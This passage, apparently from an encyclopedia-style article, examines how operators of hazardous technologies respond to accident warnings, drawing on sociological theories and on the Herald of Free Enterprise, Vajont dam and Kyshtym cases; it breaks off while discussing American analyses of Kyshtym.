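# How operators respond to accident-risk warnings about hazardous technologies

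## Warnings of accidents and the ways operators answer them

An accident-risk warning is a claim, made to an operator, a government or the public, that a technology may cause a serious unintended accident. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the technology and decides whether it keeps running. It may be an electricity company with a dam, an aircraft manufacturer, a space agency or a company that develops AI. Most operators have a regulator, a public body with the power to license, inspect or stop them. Sociologists have studied how organisations handle such warnings since the 1970s, mostly by working backwards from disasters, and they disagree about why so many warnings have little effect.

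The British ferry trade supplies a short example. The ferries of Townsend Thoresen took vehicles aboard through large bow doors, and an officer on the bridge could not see whether the doors were shut. In October 1983 the crewman responsible for closing them on the *Pride of Free Enterprise* fell asleep, and the ship left Dover with her doors open. Nobody came to harm. In June 1985 her captain wrote to managers ashore and asked for indicator lights on the bridge. The formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen later printed the comments that the managers wrote on his request. One asked whether captains needed an indicator to tell them that the storekeeper was "awake and sober"; another remarked that the company already paid someone to close the doors. The company fitted no lights. On 6 March 1987 a sister ship, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sailed from Zeebrugge in Belgium with her bow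 doors open, while the man who should have closed them slept in his cabin. She flooded and capsized. The death toll in MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) is 193. (MAIB is the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which Britain set up in 1989 as one result of the inquiry.)

The Dover sailing of 1983 was a precursor, meaning an earlier, smaller event that shares a cause with a later accident. People warning of an accident can cite a precursor as evidence of the danger, but an operator can cite the same event as evidence of safety, because the ship returned safely.

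### Who warns, and of what

How an operator answers a warning depends partly on who gives it. An employee often knows the equipment best but depends on the operator for a living. An outside expert can speak more freely but may lack the operator's data. A journalist can reach the public, but the operator can easily reply that she is not an engineer. A rival state may have good intelligence, but it has such an obvious motive to exaggerate that the operator can dismiss even a true report as propaganda.

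The content of a warning matters at least as much. When a warning names a defect, someone can inspect it and usually repair it. A probability is harder to settle. If a critic expects one severe accident in a few hundred years of operation and the operator expects one in a million years, decades without an accident can seem to both to confirm their estimates. A general fear, such as that a whole technology is beyond its makers' control, gives the operator nothing to repair, so it can only argue or stop using the technology. By these standards, the captain's request was about as easy to answer as a warning can be, because it came from a trusted employee, named a defect and proposed the remedy.

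Operators, and the governments that stand behind them, draw on a fairly short list of answers.

- Suppression: the operator or the state uses prosecution, dismissal or censorship to silence the warner.
- Discrediting the source: someone attacks the warner's motive, loyalty or competence and leaves the claim itself alone.
- Concealment: the operator keeps back information that would bear the warning out, whether from the public, the regulator or its own staff.
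- Reassurance by number: the operator replies with a calculated probability so small that the hazard seems negligible.
- Deferral: the operator orders more study and carries on unchanged in the meantime.
- Partial fix: the operator takes a measure that addresses the warning but leaves the hazard in place.
- Published analysis: the operator sets out its reasoning about the feared accident in enough detail for outsiders to check it.
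- Stopping or redesigning: the operator shuts the technology down, or changes it so that the hazard goes away.

An operator may give several of these answers in turn, or two at once. An answer's type does not by itself make it wrong. A reassuring number may be correct, and some questions do need more study. The ferry managers' jokes are closest to a mild form of discrediting the source, because the managers made fun of the request and never addressed the defect.

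### Failures of foresight

The British sociologist Barry Turner offered the earliest of the general explanations in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that disasters are "failures of foresight" with a long incubation period, during which people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard. He began with the public inquiries into three disasters. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, reprints his summary of what the disasters had in common, including rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from larger ones, neglect of outsiders' complaints, and a tendency to play down danger as it emerged.

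In the incubation period before a disaster, organisations filter out warning signals or fail to recognise them as warnings, according to Choo (2008) in *Organizational Disasters*. *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes three ways this happens. At Enron, the signals seemed consistent with what people in the company already believed. At Barings Bank, people noticed the signals but did not act. In the case of the Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers, no one in an organisation had enough of the information to see the whole problem.

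Turner's theory predicts that an operator will mostly fail to recognise a warning as a warning. The operator will interpret the claim as something familiar, more readily when the claim comes from outside. Its papers should then show inattention or misunderstanding, not a decision to live with a known danger. Turner limited his theory to chains of events that nobody perceives correctly. Where the only cause of an event is a wrong response to a warning that people had recognised, he thought it more likely to be what we would call an accident. An operator that understood its warning and refused to act would therefore fall largely outside his theory. He blurred this boundary a little by adding that powerful organisations get to specify which hazards count as hazards.

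The theory also covers the aftermath of an accident, when an inquiry turns a muddle of memos and half-noticed events into a well-defined problem with well-defined remedies, which the wider culture can then absorb. The *Herald* inquiry fits this closely. A captain had described the hazard in a memo two years before the capsize. After the inquiry, a minister told the House of Lords that the government had followed up its recommendations through the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of statutory instruments (Hansard, 1990).

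In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 to challenge the idea that every failure reflects an error that someone could in principle have foreseen. He calls the exceptions "epistemic accidents". If he is right, some disasters had no true warning, and anyone who searches the files for one will find only remarks that look prophetic in hindsight.

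### Normal accidents and organisational interests

The American sociologist Charles Perrow attributed accidents to the technology. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and its argument depends on two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the staff cannot follow. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Where a system has both properties, small failures that would be harmless on their own will sooner or later combine into an accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. But he wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and only "a substantial minority"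 from unexpected interactions.

After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow granted that recent history was full of ignored warnings and failed regulation. But *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow 2011), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that even good regulation and close attention to warnings cannot eliminate the possibility of catastrophe, and its abstract ends by calling some systems "just too dangerous to exist". His theory therefore implies little about how politely or honestly an operator will treat someone who gives a warning, but it predicts that the operator's answer will often make no difference. An operator may take a warning seriously, repair the defect, and still suffer an accident through a combination of failures that nobody had warned about. On this theory, only the last of the eight answers is certain to protect anyone.

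A rival school, high reliability theory, held that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology with very few severe accidents. Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have stronger reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan largely sided with Perrow, but gave more weight to politics inside the organisation, where commanders and offices have budgets, careers and reputations to protect. Ding (2024), who studies how software development contributes to military accidents, complains that scholarship on such accidents has been preoccupied with the debate between the two theories.

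In Sagan's view, a unit that receives a warning will handle it in the way that harms the unit least. It may keep the warning to itself, blame a junior employee, or give the regulator a more favourable account. If so, concealment and discrediting the source should be common, and organisations should learn less from precursors than they could, because an honest account of a near miss embarrasses someone. This may remain true even after a disaster. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a study of four actors after the ferry *Estonia* sank in 1994, criticises earlier models of learning for assuming that organisations always seek valid new knowledge, and brings conflict and politics back into the explanation.

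### Normalization of deviance and the amoral calculator

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, based her explanation on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She uses the term "normalization of deviance" for when people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. She also describes structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy unintentionally keep safety information from those who decide. Her theory predicts that operators will take a warning through the proper channels, measure it against a standard that has already slipped, and politely reject it. The people who overrule the warner sincerely believe that the system is safe, and the burden of proof shifts to the objector, who has to show that it is dangerous.

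Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that because the drift happens through rule-following, a developer can complete all its safety procedures and still have a catastrophe. They support this by analogy with three older disasters, so the claim is more a hypothesis about AI developers than a finding.

Vaughan had expected a different explanation when she began. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report on the accident seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". The phrase echoes the "amoral calculator" model, which Robert Kagan and John Scholz discussed in 1984 and which is the main rival to all the explanations above. A manager in this model knows the rule and the harm from breaking it, weighs the gain against the likely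 penalty, and breaks the rule when the gain is larger.

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, presents the best evidence for the rational choice model before arguing against it. In a price-fixing case among American makers of heavy electrical equipment, chief executives said they had known their collusion was illegal and harmful. In the Pinto case, on her reading of the documents, Ford compared the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost without one, and continued production. She then cites evidence against the model, starting with criminologist Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which he found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. She also cites interviews from which Sally Simpson concluded that most managers "do not think in deterrence terms".

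Neither side's evidence is strong. Grabosky's count covers public bodies, so it is weak evidence about a carmaker under price competition. Vaughan herself points out that the support for the model comes from accounts given after the fact, and that the interviews and surveys that test it put people in situations unlike their real work. It is also easy to attribute a motive after a fatal accident. Catino (2026), in *Forms of Knowledge and Regimes of Truth*, argues that the best-known story about Italy's Vajont dam, in which the owner rushed its tests to sell at a high price, has no factual or economic basis.

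If the calculator model is right, an operator understands the warning and repairs the defect when the repair costs less than the expected claims and fines. Otherwise it conceals what it knows. Heavier penalties should then lead to better responses. Vaughan's theory implies that they will do much less, because people who believe they are acting safely don't think they are committing a violation. A regulator choosing between larger fines and a different way of reviewing safety decisions needs to know which theory is closer to the truth.

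### What the cases can test

When an operator carries on despite a warning and people die, the outward events fit all these theories. Telling the theories apart requires knowing what the people in charge understood at the time and what it would have cost them to act. On the *Herald*, indicator lights were cheap compared with a ship, so an operator competently weighing costs against risks should have bought them. The managers' comments suggest they could not imagine a crew sailing with the doors open, although one of their own crews had done it. That is close to Turner's account, and also to Vaughan's, since the earlier lapse had done no damage and was easy to accept. Production pressure was also present, as the Sheen investigation found that the company pressed its officers to leave the berth early. A single refusal can have more than one cause, and most of the larger cases are less clear-cut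 than this one.

The following cases, which run from Vajont to particle colliders and then to AI developers, were chosen because they are well documented and show different answers to warnings. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often operators ignore warnings or how often warnings turn out to be right, especially since people forget most false alarms and hindsight makes the true ones look plainer than they were. Perrow, in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own three disasters, which they offer as evidence of how the drift works and not of how often it ends in failure.

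The remedy would be to study operators that stayed safe under the same strains. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) notes that the field lacks such comparisons and attempts one between NASA's shuttle programme and American air traffic control. The government had underfunded both for years, but only NASA's programme suffered repeated catastrophic failures.

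## The Vajont dam: a journalist prosecuted for her warning (1959–1963)

The Vajont dam stands in a narrow gorge in the Italian Alps, about 100 kilometres north of Venice. The Società Adriatica di Elettricità (SADE), a private electricity company, started building it in 1957, and at about 261 metres it was the tallest arch dam in the world. The villages of Erto and Casso lay above the reservoir, and the small town of Longarone lay below the dam, where the gorge opens into the Piave valley. The disaster came from Mount Toc, on the south side of the lake. The dam itself never broke and is still standing.

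An ancient landslide rested on thin layers of clay on the flank of Mount Toc. When SADE filled the reservoir, water entered the slope and weakened its hold on the clay. Heavy rain had the same effect. The slope then began to creep towards the lake. *Vajont Dam (Italy, 1963)*, a case study for dam engineers, gives the following measurements of the creep, rounded here and in metric units.

| Date | Lake level above sea level | Movement of the slope |
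|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 700 m | 13 mm a day |
| March 1963 | lowered | none |
| July 1963 | 705 m | 5 mm a day |
| Later in summer 1963 | 710 m | over 30 mm a day |
| 4 October 1963 | falling | almost 200 mm a day |

The engineers tried to control the slope's creep by raising and lowering the lake. Early readings were encouraging, since the slope stopped when the lake went down and moved more slowly at 705 metres than it had at 700. After the lake peaked in 1963, they began to lower it again, but the slope kept accelerating.

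At 10:39 p.m. on 9 October 1963, about 260 million cubic metres of rock slid into the reservoir at around 100 kilometres an hour. The rock had roughly twice the volume of the water and came down in less than 45 seconds. The slide sent a wave over the dam that rose more than 100 metres above the crest and reached Longarone about four minutes after the slide. Of an estimated 1,328 people in the town, 1,269 died. Catino puts the total at 1,910 deaths, though some counts exceed 2,000.

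### Merlin's articles and her trial

Tina Merlin had fought in the Resistance as a young woman, and since 1951 she had reported from the province of Belluno for l'Unità, the daily paper of the Italian Communist Party. On 5 May 1959 the paper printed her account of a meeting in Erto, where heads of families had formed a consortium against SADE. Much of the article was about expropriated land, but the villagers also feared that the reservoir would erode unstable ground and that their houses might sink into the lake. They were thinking of the rockslide six weeks earlier at the nearby Pontesei reservoir, part of the same hydroelectric system, where three million cubic metres of rock had fallen into the water and killed a worker.

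The authorities charged Merlin and her editor, Orazio Pizzigoni, with spreading "false and tendentious news aimed at disturbing public order". The environmental historian Marco Armiero describes the case in *Vajont* (2026). Three people from Erto told the court in Milan about cracked walls, tremors and the slide at Pontesei, and on 30 November 1960 the judges acquitted both journalists. They held that Merlin had reported legitimate facts and criticisms and could not have disturbed a valley that was already deeply worried. The verdict did not oblige SADE or the ministry to do anything about the mountain.

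By then there was better evidence than the villagers' testimony. On 4 November 1960, with the lake at 645 metres, about 700,000 cubic metres of rock fell from Toc into the water. Observers also found an M-shaped crack on the mountainside, about a metre wide and 2.5 kilometres long, which outlined the area that would fail three years later. Merlin reported the slide, and on 21 February 1961 she warned in l'Unità that 50 million cubic metres might fall into the lake. By her account, the provincial council had voted unanimously that month to ask for SADE's concessions to be withdrawn, and nobody replied.

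SADE lowered the water and dug a bypass tunnel so that the lake would not overflow if a slide cut it in two. The tunnel would have kept the reservoir usable and, as Catino points out, protected Erto from flooding, but it did nothing to stabilize the slope. In December 1960, the state commission responsible for testing the dam saw no immediate danger and recommended further monitoring. SADE resumed filling the reservoir the following autumn, when the tunnel was finished.

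### What SADE knew, and the tests at Nove

SADE had evidence from geologists, as well as from a communist newspaper, that Toc was unstable. The Austrian geologist Leopold Müller, whom the company had engaged, identified an unstable mass there in 1957. The geologist Edoardo Semenza, son of the dam's designer Carlo Semenza, then discovered the ancient landslide and described it in a report with his colleague Franco Giudici. Carlo Semenza asked his son to temper the conclusions. Edoardo later maintained that the changes were formalities, but when the matter came up at the criminal trial, l'Unità's *Se il Vajont frana pazienza* (1969) presented it as two geologists forced to scale down their warning. In February 1961 Müller estimated the mass at about 200 million cubic metres, far closer to the actual volume than Merlin's figure of the same month. In April Carlo Semenza wrote to a friend that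 "things are probably bigger than us".

So the people in charge had recognised the hazard but had not agreed on what it was. SADE's consultants disagreed about whether the slide was shallow or deep, old or new, and one mass or two, and according to Catino none of them suggested that it would move as fast as it did. Armiero reports that Müller thought no artificial means could stop the slide, while Catino reports that he thought it was largely controllable. Both could be true if Müller expected to slow a movement that he could not prevent.

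To find out what a slide would do to the lake, SADE commissioned tests at a hydraulics centre at Nove in 1961–1962. Augusto Ghetti of the University of Padua built a 1:200 model of the basin and ran 22 experiments, using gravel to represent the rock. SADE supplied the volume, shape and duration of the slide. Ghetti concluded that with the lake at 700 metres, the reservoir would be "absolutely safe" even in the most catastrophic foreseeable slide. He also recommended more research, which SADE declined. The company then requested and got permission from the authorities to fill the lake to 715 metres, but did not tell them what Ghetti had advised.

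Investigators later accused SADE of deliberately concealing technical information from ministry officials. They also faulted the officials. Three engineers who oversaw the dam for the state, Francesco Penta, Francesco Sensidoni and Curzio Batini, knew about the experiments but did not ask for the results in good time.

The 700-metre limit that SADE kept back was wrong, so disclosing it might not have saved Longarone. A regulator who had seen it might well have refused the higher level, and the slope might never have reached the speeds of autumn 1963. But when the slide came, the lake stood at 700.4 metres, almost exactly the level that Ghetti had called safe, and the wave still cleared the dam by more than 100 metres. (In 1967 a French laboratory repeated the experiments with compacted material instead of gravel and got different results.) On the last evening, callers spoke of "maybe a little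 water over the dam tonight", which is about what someone who trusted the model would have expected.

### A communist story

Bianchizza and Frigerio found in *Domination of or Adaptation to Nature?* (2013) that l'Unità was the only national newspaper that followed events at Vajont before the disaster. SADE and its two heads had been among the owners of Il Gazzettino, the main daily of the north-east, which later passed to the Christian Democrats, the governing party. The journalist Armando Gervasoni, unable to report the villagers' alarm and the discovery of the landslide, put them into a novel. He had just finished it when the mountainside collapsed, according to the Italian publisher Cierre Edizioni (2023).

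The national public therefore heard the warning only as communist news about a private monopoly, which gave anyone who distrusted the party a reason to distrust the story. Edoardo Semenza, who knew better than most that the slope was unstable, still wrote that Merlin's politics had led her to view the affair with partisan prejudice. Villagers' warnings were dismissed too, even without a link to the party. The wife of a worker at the dam recalled that when her husband reported cracks and leaning trees, his superiors answered that mountain people could not understand such things. Politics made the warnings easier to dismiss but cannot be the whole explanation, because SADE also kept filling the reservoir after its own consultant had described a slide four times the size of the one Merlin described.

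After the disaster the press split along the same line. In her first dispatch, sent from a roadblock on 10 October, Merlin wrote that the dam had given way, one of the accidents she had feared. The next day l'Unità (1963) declared on its front page that people were responsible. In an article inside, reprinted in Mondadori Education's *9 ottobre. Il disastro del Vajont* (2024), Merlin called the disaster a genocide and claimed that it had happened exactly as she had described.

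Indro Montanelli, then Italy's most influential journalist and an outspoken anti-communist, attacked l'Unità and denied that anyone was to blame. The magazine Domenica del Corriere and a Christian Democrat poster called the communists "jackals" exploiting the dead. The source for both is *vajont dam*, a web page that copies an old Wikipedia article, so the details deserve some caution. According to the Environment & Society Portal, conservative papers generally called the event natural and unavoidable and pointed out that the dam had held, while opposition papers blamed human error. The dam's strength was irrelevant, because the mistake was filling the lake beneath that slope. But Merlin's claim to have described the event exactly was also untrue.

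### The criminal judgments

In February 1968 the investigating magistrate, Mario Fabbri, indicted eleven people from SADE, the state and ENEL, the national electricity agency that had taken over the dam in March 1963. Two of them died before the trial, and a third, the engineer Mario Pancini, killed himself the day before it opened. As the investigation was ending, SADE offered the survivors 10 billion lire to withdraw from the criminal case as civil parties. Cierre Edizioni (2018) gives the rates as 1.5 million lire for a child, 1 million for a parent and 750,000 for a spouse. Erto's council refused the offer unanimously, and Longarone's accepted it by a narrow majority.

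The court at L'Aquila, far from the valley, gave judgment on 17 December 1969. Prosecutors had asked for up to 21 years. The judges convicted SADE's engineer Alberico Biadene and two officials, Batini and Almo Violin, of multiple manslaughter and sentenced them to six years each. They acquitted everyone of causing a landslide disaster, reasoning that the authorities had already cleared the area beneath the slope, so the landslide had put nobody there in concrete danger.

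The appeal court rejected that reasoning in 1970. Roadblocks and a ban on entry below the 730-metre contour had not guaranteed that the area was empty, and the court found Biadene and Sensidoni guilty. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, heard the case quickly because the statute of limitations was about to run out, and upheld the findings in March 1971. Biadene received five years and Sensidoni three years and eight months, and a pardon took three years off each sentence.

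### Catino's reappraisal

The version of Vajont that most Italians know comes more from Merlin than from the courts. Her book appeared in 1983. Marco Paolini drew on it for a stage monologue, which some 3.5 million people watched on television in 1997, and a feature film followed in 2001. In this version, Merlin had foreseen the catastrophe, and SADE knew the risk but hurried to test the dam to get a better price when selling it to the state. Catino, a sociologist of organisations, re-examined the documents and disputes both claims.

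He finds that Merlin's articles before the disaster considered a rupture of the dam or the flooding of Erto, but never mentioned a displacement wave going over an intact dam, which is what destroyed Longarone. He notes that the press fell silent between 1961 and 1963, when the danger was growing. Armiero, who openly takes Merlin's side, concedes that she seemed to underestimate the risk to Longarone. He thinks this hardly matters, because her job was to raise the alarm, and people with expertise and authority should have done the rest.

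How much Merlin's mistake about the mechanism matters depends on the decision her warning was meant to inform. She was right that the reservoir was dangerous and that a huge mass might fall into it. If the government had withdrawn SADE's concession in 1961 and left the basin empty, there would have been no wave, and her mistake would not have mattered. An evacuation plan based on her articles would have cleared Erto and Casso, where at least 158 people died, but it might well have left the people of Longarone in their homes.

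Catino's second argument is about money. Fabbri had named the supposed race to test the dam as a motive in his indictment before the story reached the theatre, and Bianchizza and Frigerio still repeated it in 2013. The state had promised SADE a construction subsidy. The company had received about 1.135 billion lire of it, and a further 283 million depended on testing. That remainder was a fifth of the subsidy, so Catino exaggerates a little when he says that SADE already had almost all of it. But after nationalisation the remainder would have gone to ENEL anyway.

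Testing could not change the price the state paid for SADE. The nationalisation law of 6 December 1962 based it on the average price of the company's shares from January 1959 to December 1961. The final figure was 122.85 billion lire for the whole company, which had about seventy plants. The 283 million lire was 0.23 per cent of that. In 1968 ENEL tried to deduct 12.42 billion lire because the landslide had put Vajont and a neighbouring power station out of use, but an appeals commission annulled the deduction, so even the loss of the plant did not lower the price.

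These figures rule out the sale as a motive for the last filling, in 1963, when the formula was law and ENEL owned the dam. They are less conclusive for the 1962 filling, because the lake reached 700 metres that November, before the law had passed, and SADE's managers may not yet have been sure how the state would pay. Ordinary production pressure also remains a possible motive, since a company that has built the world's tallest arch dam will want to use it.

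Catino rejects the picture of the engineers as amoral calculators and says that they faced a real scientific puzzle with too little knowledge to solve it. But he accepts the courts' findings and calls the negligence evident. The managers raised the lake above 700 metres despite clear signs that the slope was unstable, made no allowance for the heavy rain, failed to study the mountain's structure adequately, and reassured people when they should have taken precautions. Catino also does not dispute the responsibility of the public bodies that should have supervised them. His view of the fault is close to that of Fabbri, who believed there was a race to test the dam but still framed the charges as negligence.

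## The Kyshtym explosion: a true report rejected as fiction and propaganda (1976–1989)

Six years before the Vajont landslide, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet weapons. The accident took its name from Kyshtym, the nearest large town. The Soviet government admitted nothing for more than thirty years. When Zhores Medvedev, an exiled biologist, mentioned the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority told a reporter that the story was rubbish. Medvedev was reporting an accident that had already happened, not warning of a future one as Tina Merlin had, but he too got part of it wrong.

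### The accident, and why it was also a warning

Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself. Mayak kept this waste in water-cooled metal tanks inside concrete vaults. A full tank held 70 to 80 tons, mostly nitrate salts. A 2017 paper by A. V. Akleyev and colleagues, which Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes at length, uses Soviet records to describe the accident. In September 1957 the temperature control on tank 14 failed, and too little cooling water got through. The water in the waste evaporated, the dry salts heated to 330–350 °C, and on 29 September they exploded.

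James Mahaffey, who has written a history of nuclear accidents, gives a less forgiving account. He says that a cooling pipe broke in 1956, and that the engineers turned off the water and forgot about the tank because digging it up would have been a lot of work. Over the next year, the nitrates and acetates inside turned into a mixture much like a fertiliser bomb. In both accounts the explosion was chemical, not nuclear, a distinction that later caused much confusion.

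About nine-tenths of the radioactive material came down within five kilometres. The wind carried the rest, some two million curies, to the north-east. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.)

A report of a past accident is also a warning if the same hazard exists elsewhere, and other countries that made plutonium had the same kind of waste. The United States built 149 single-shell storage tanks at Hanford, in Washington State, between 1944 and 1964. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for the US Department of Energy, acknowledged that the allegations "bear heavily on the whole question of nuclear waste disposal in the US". If a Soviet tank had exploded after losing its cooling, people living near Hanford had good reason to ask how reliable the cooling was there. Soviet secrecy, which also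 hid defects in Soviet reactors before Chernobyl, had kept this warning from foreign operators as well as from the Soviet public.

### A passing remark and the replies to it

Medvedev was a geneticist whom the Soviet authorities put in a psychiatric hospital for writing a book about T. D. Lysenko, the charlatan whom Stalin favoured in biology. They later took away his citizenship, and from 1973 he lived in London. In his New Scientist article *Two decades of dissidence*, Medvedev (1976) explained how Soviet scientists had come to oppose their government, and gave a catastrophe in the Urals as one reason. He wrote that reactor waste had lain in shallow burial grounds for years until nuclear reactions overheated it and it exploded "like a violent volcano". By his account, winds blew the dust for hundreds of miles, tens of thousands of people suffered, and hundreds died.

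He added that nuclear scientists had often warned about this method of waste disposal and that nobody had taken them seriously. If so, there had been an accident-risk warning before the explosion as well. But he did not name any of these scientists, and he described burying the waste, not storing it in cooled tanks.

He also gave the wrong year, 1958, and the wrong place. In *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of a briefing it received, scientists from Oak Ridge National Laboratory point out that the town he named is more than 300 kilometres west of the contaminated area.

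A few days after the article appeared, a reporter asked Sir John Hill, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, to comment. Patterson (1979), who openly sides with Medvedev in a review of his later book, quotes Hill's reply as "rubbish", "pure science fiction" and "a figment of the imagination". British and foreign media widely quoted these remarks. Medvedev was astonished, because he had assumed that Western experts already knew about the accident.

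Hill is on record as flatly denying that the event happened. He discredited Medvedev only by implying that he had made the story up, and nothing in the remarks that Patterson reports concerns Medvedev's politics. The Oak Ridge scientists, who listed the main events of the affair on a slide in 1979, called Hill's reply the "science fiction" response. People who retell the story often say that Western colleagues called the report propaganda. Someone may well have used that word at the time, but it isn't in the reply that newspapers carried around the world.

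In December 1976 a second émigré, Lev Tumerman, described a drive between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in a letter to the Jerusalem Post. He had run a biophysics laboratory in Moscow before moving to Israel. A road sign had told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres and to go as fast as they could. On both sides of the road he saw no villages, fields or herds, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Soran and Stillman date the drive to 1960, while *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) dates it to 1961.

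When Tumerman wrote to Soran and Stillman, he carefully separated what he had seen from what people in the region had told him. He had seen an evacuated area of at least 100 to 150 square kilometres. He had only heard that an explosion at a military plant near Kyshtym was the cause, and he said that nobody knew what kind of explosion it was. His testimony was therefore strong evidence of an evacuation but only weak evidence of a waste accident.

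The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been collecting similar rumours since the 1950s. In November 1977 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, obtained 14 CIA documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency withheld 15 more, mainly for national security reasons. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, the first report dated from 23 May 1958. It recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels Fair had independently said that an accidental atomic explosion that spring was widely known about in the Soviet Union. Most people accepted the version that "only several score died".

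These files show that the CIA had reason to suspect an accident 18 years before Hill dismissed the idea, though not that it knew what had happened. Not every item in them is independent evidence. A March 1977 passage describing an empty stretch of road with warning signs and bare chimneys is so close to Tumerman's letter that it probably came from him. There is no sign that Hill had seen any of the material, but the rumour had also appeared in newspapers. In April 1958 the New York Times carried a Danish report that a "catastrophic accident" had interrupted Soviet weapons tests.

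Medvedev later spoke at Los Alamos. Afterwards the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, and the physicist Edward Teller, a long-standing advocate of nuclear power, discounted his findings and challenged him to produce "concrete evidence". Patterson objects that they must have known a Soviet exile could not go and collect any, and that it was unclear what they would have accepted. The request was still fair given how large his claim was, and Medvedev managed to meet much of it through library research.

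### Evidence from deer and pike

The accident had given Soviet scientists a huge contaminated area in which to study how radioactive substances move through soil, water and living things. Medvedev knew about this work because a former professor of his had invited him to join it in 1958. He refused because he would have had to accept a ban on publication, but he knew the names of colleagues who had agreed. Those names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when the censors relaxed a little and papers began to appear describing "experimental" contamination of lakes, animals and forests in unnamed places.

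Medvedev gathered more than a hundred of these papers and asked whether any experimenter could have set up what they described. Two of the lakes covered 4.5 and 11.3 square kilometres. One team had collected 21 deer, which only a population spread over a large area could sustain. Strontium-90 in the soil was thousands of times above the level left by weapons tests, enough to harm the animals and so spoil a study of how the substance moved through them. The combination of trees, animals, soils and lakes pointed to one region, which one author had apparently named as Chelyabinsk province.

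This was good detective work, but it contained at least one very large mistake. Medvedev estimated that the land draining into one lake had held a billion curies of strontium-90. The Oak Ridge scientists replied that this was more than all the strontium in Hanford's waste tanks after decades of production, and more than the Soviet reactors of the 1950s could have made. They thought the lake itself held about a thousandth of that amount or less. They concluded that Medvedev, a geneticist, had strayed outside his training, but that the evidence still deserved another look by people who knew the field.

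### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, both U.S. government nuclear laboratories, examined the same claim within about three years of each other and reached opposite conclusions.

The Oak Ridge group, under the ecologist Stanley Auerbach, went back to the Soviet papers. At first it agreed with Medvedev that an accident had probably released radioactive material into the air, but it doubted that a store of old waste had exploded, because the proportions of the isotopes were wrong. Nuclear fission produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in roughly equal activity, and both have half-lives of about thirty years, so ordinary waste should contain similar amounts of both. The Soviet land studies reported over a hundred times more strontium than caesium. In one lake study, the shorter-lived cerium-144 was dominant at the start, which meant that the waste had been only one or two years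 old.

Auerbach's group inferred that the caesium had left the waste before the accident. Either a high-temperature process had boiled it off, or the Soviets had removed it deliberately, perhaps to make radiation sources for preserving food. The group also listed ways such waste could explode, including nitrates detonating in a storage tank.

A more confident assessment appeared in Science in July 1980. In *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980) wrote that the accident "appears to have been confirmed". The most likely cause was "the chemical explosion of high-level radioactive wastes" at a military plutonium site, according to a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. They thought that at least 25 to 100 square kilometres were heavily contaminated and that contamination clearly above the level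 of weapons fallout could cover more than 1,000 square kilometres.

The records that Akleyev and colleagues used confirm this. The waste in tank 14 had been out of the reactor for about a year, and it was low in caesium because the plant had extracted it. Auerbach's group had worked out both facts from Soviet ecology papers, without seeing any documents about the tank.

Other American scientists reasoned from how a waste tank ought to work. In Science in 1979, W. Stratton and colleagues called a steam explosion in a tank "most improbable", because engineers know exactly how much heat the waste gives off and could make the cooling "highly reliable". They suggested that the contamination was fallout from Soviet bomb tests on Novaya Zemlya, more than a thousand miles to the north, and doubted that an event of this size could stay so quiet for twenty years. Their first argument has the same flaw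 as the ferry managers' faith in the man paid to close the doors. They were probably right about what good engineers could build but, as Understanding Society points out, they assumed that the people running the plant would look after it.

Soran and Stillman, in January 1982, also started from an American plant. Assuming that the Soviets had copied Hanford, they worked out what Hanford's methods would have done in the Urals. Hanford's reactors took cooling water from the Columbia River and returned it. The Techa, the small river below the Soviet plant, has about a thousandth of the Columbia's flow, so the same practice would have poisoned its valley. Acid fumes from the plant's 150-metre chimney would have fallen as acid rain and killed the vegetation, which could account for Tumerman's "dead" land. (Their source for the effects of acid rain was a Reader's Digest article.) The authorities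 would have had to move the farmers out and burn their houses, leaving the chimneys. Wind might have spread contaminated dust from a dried-up waste pond.

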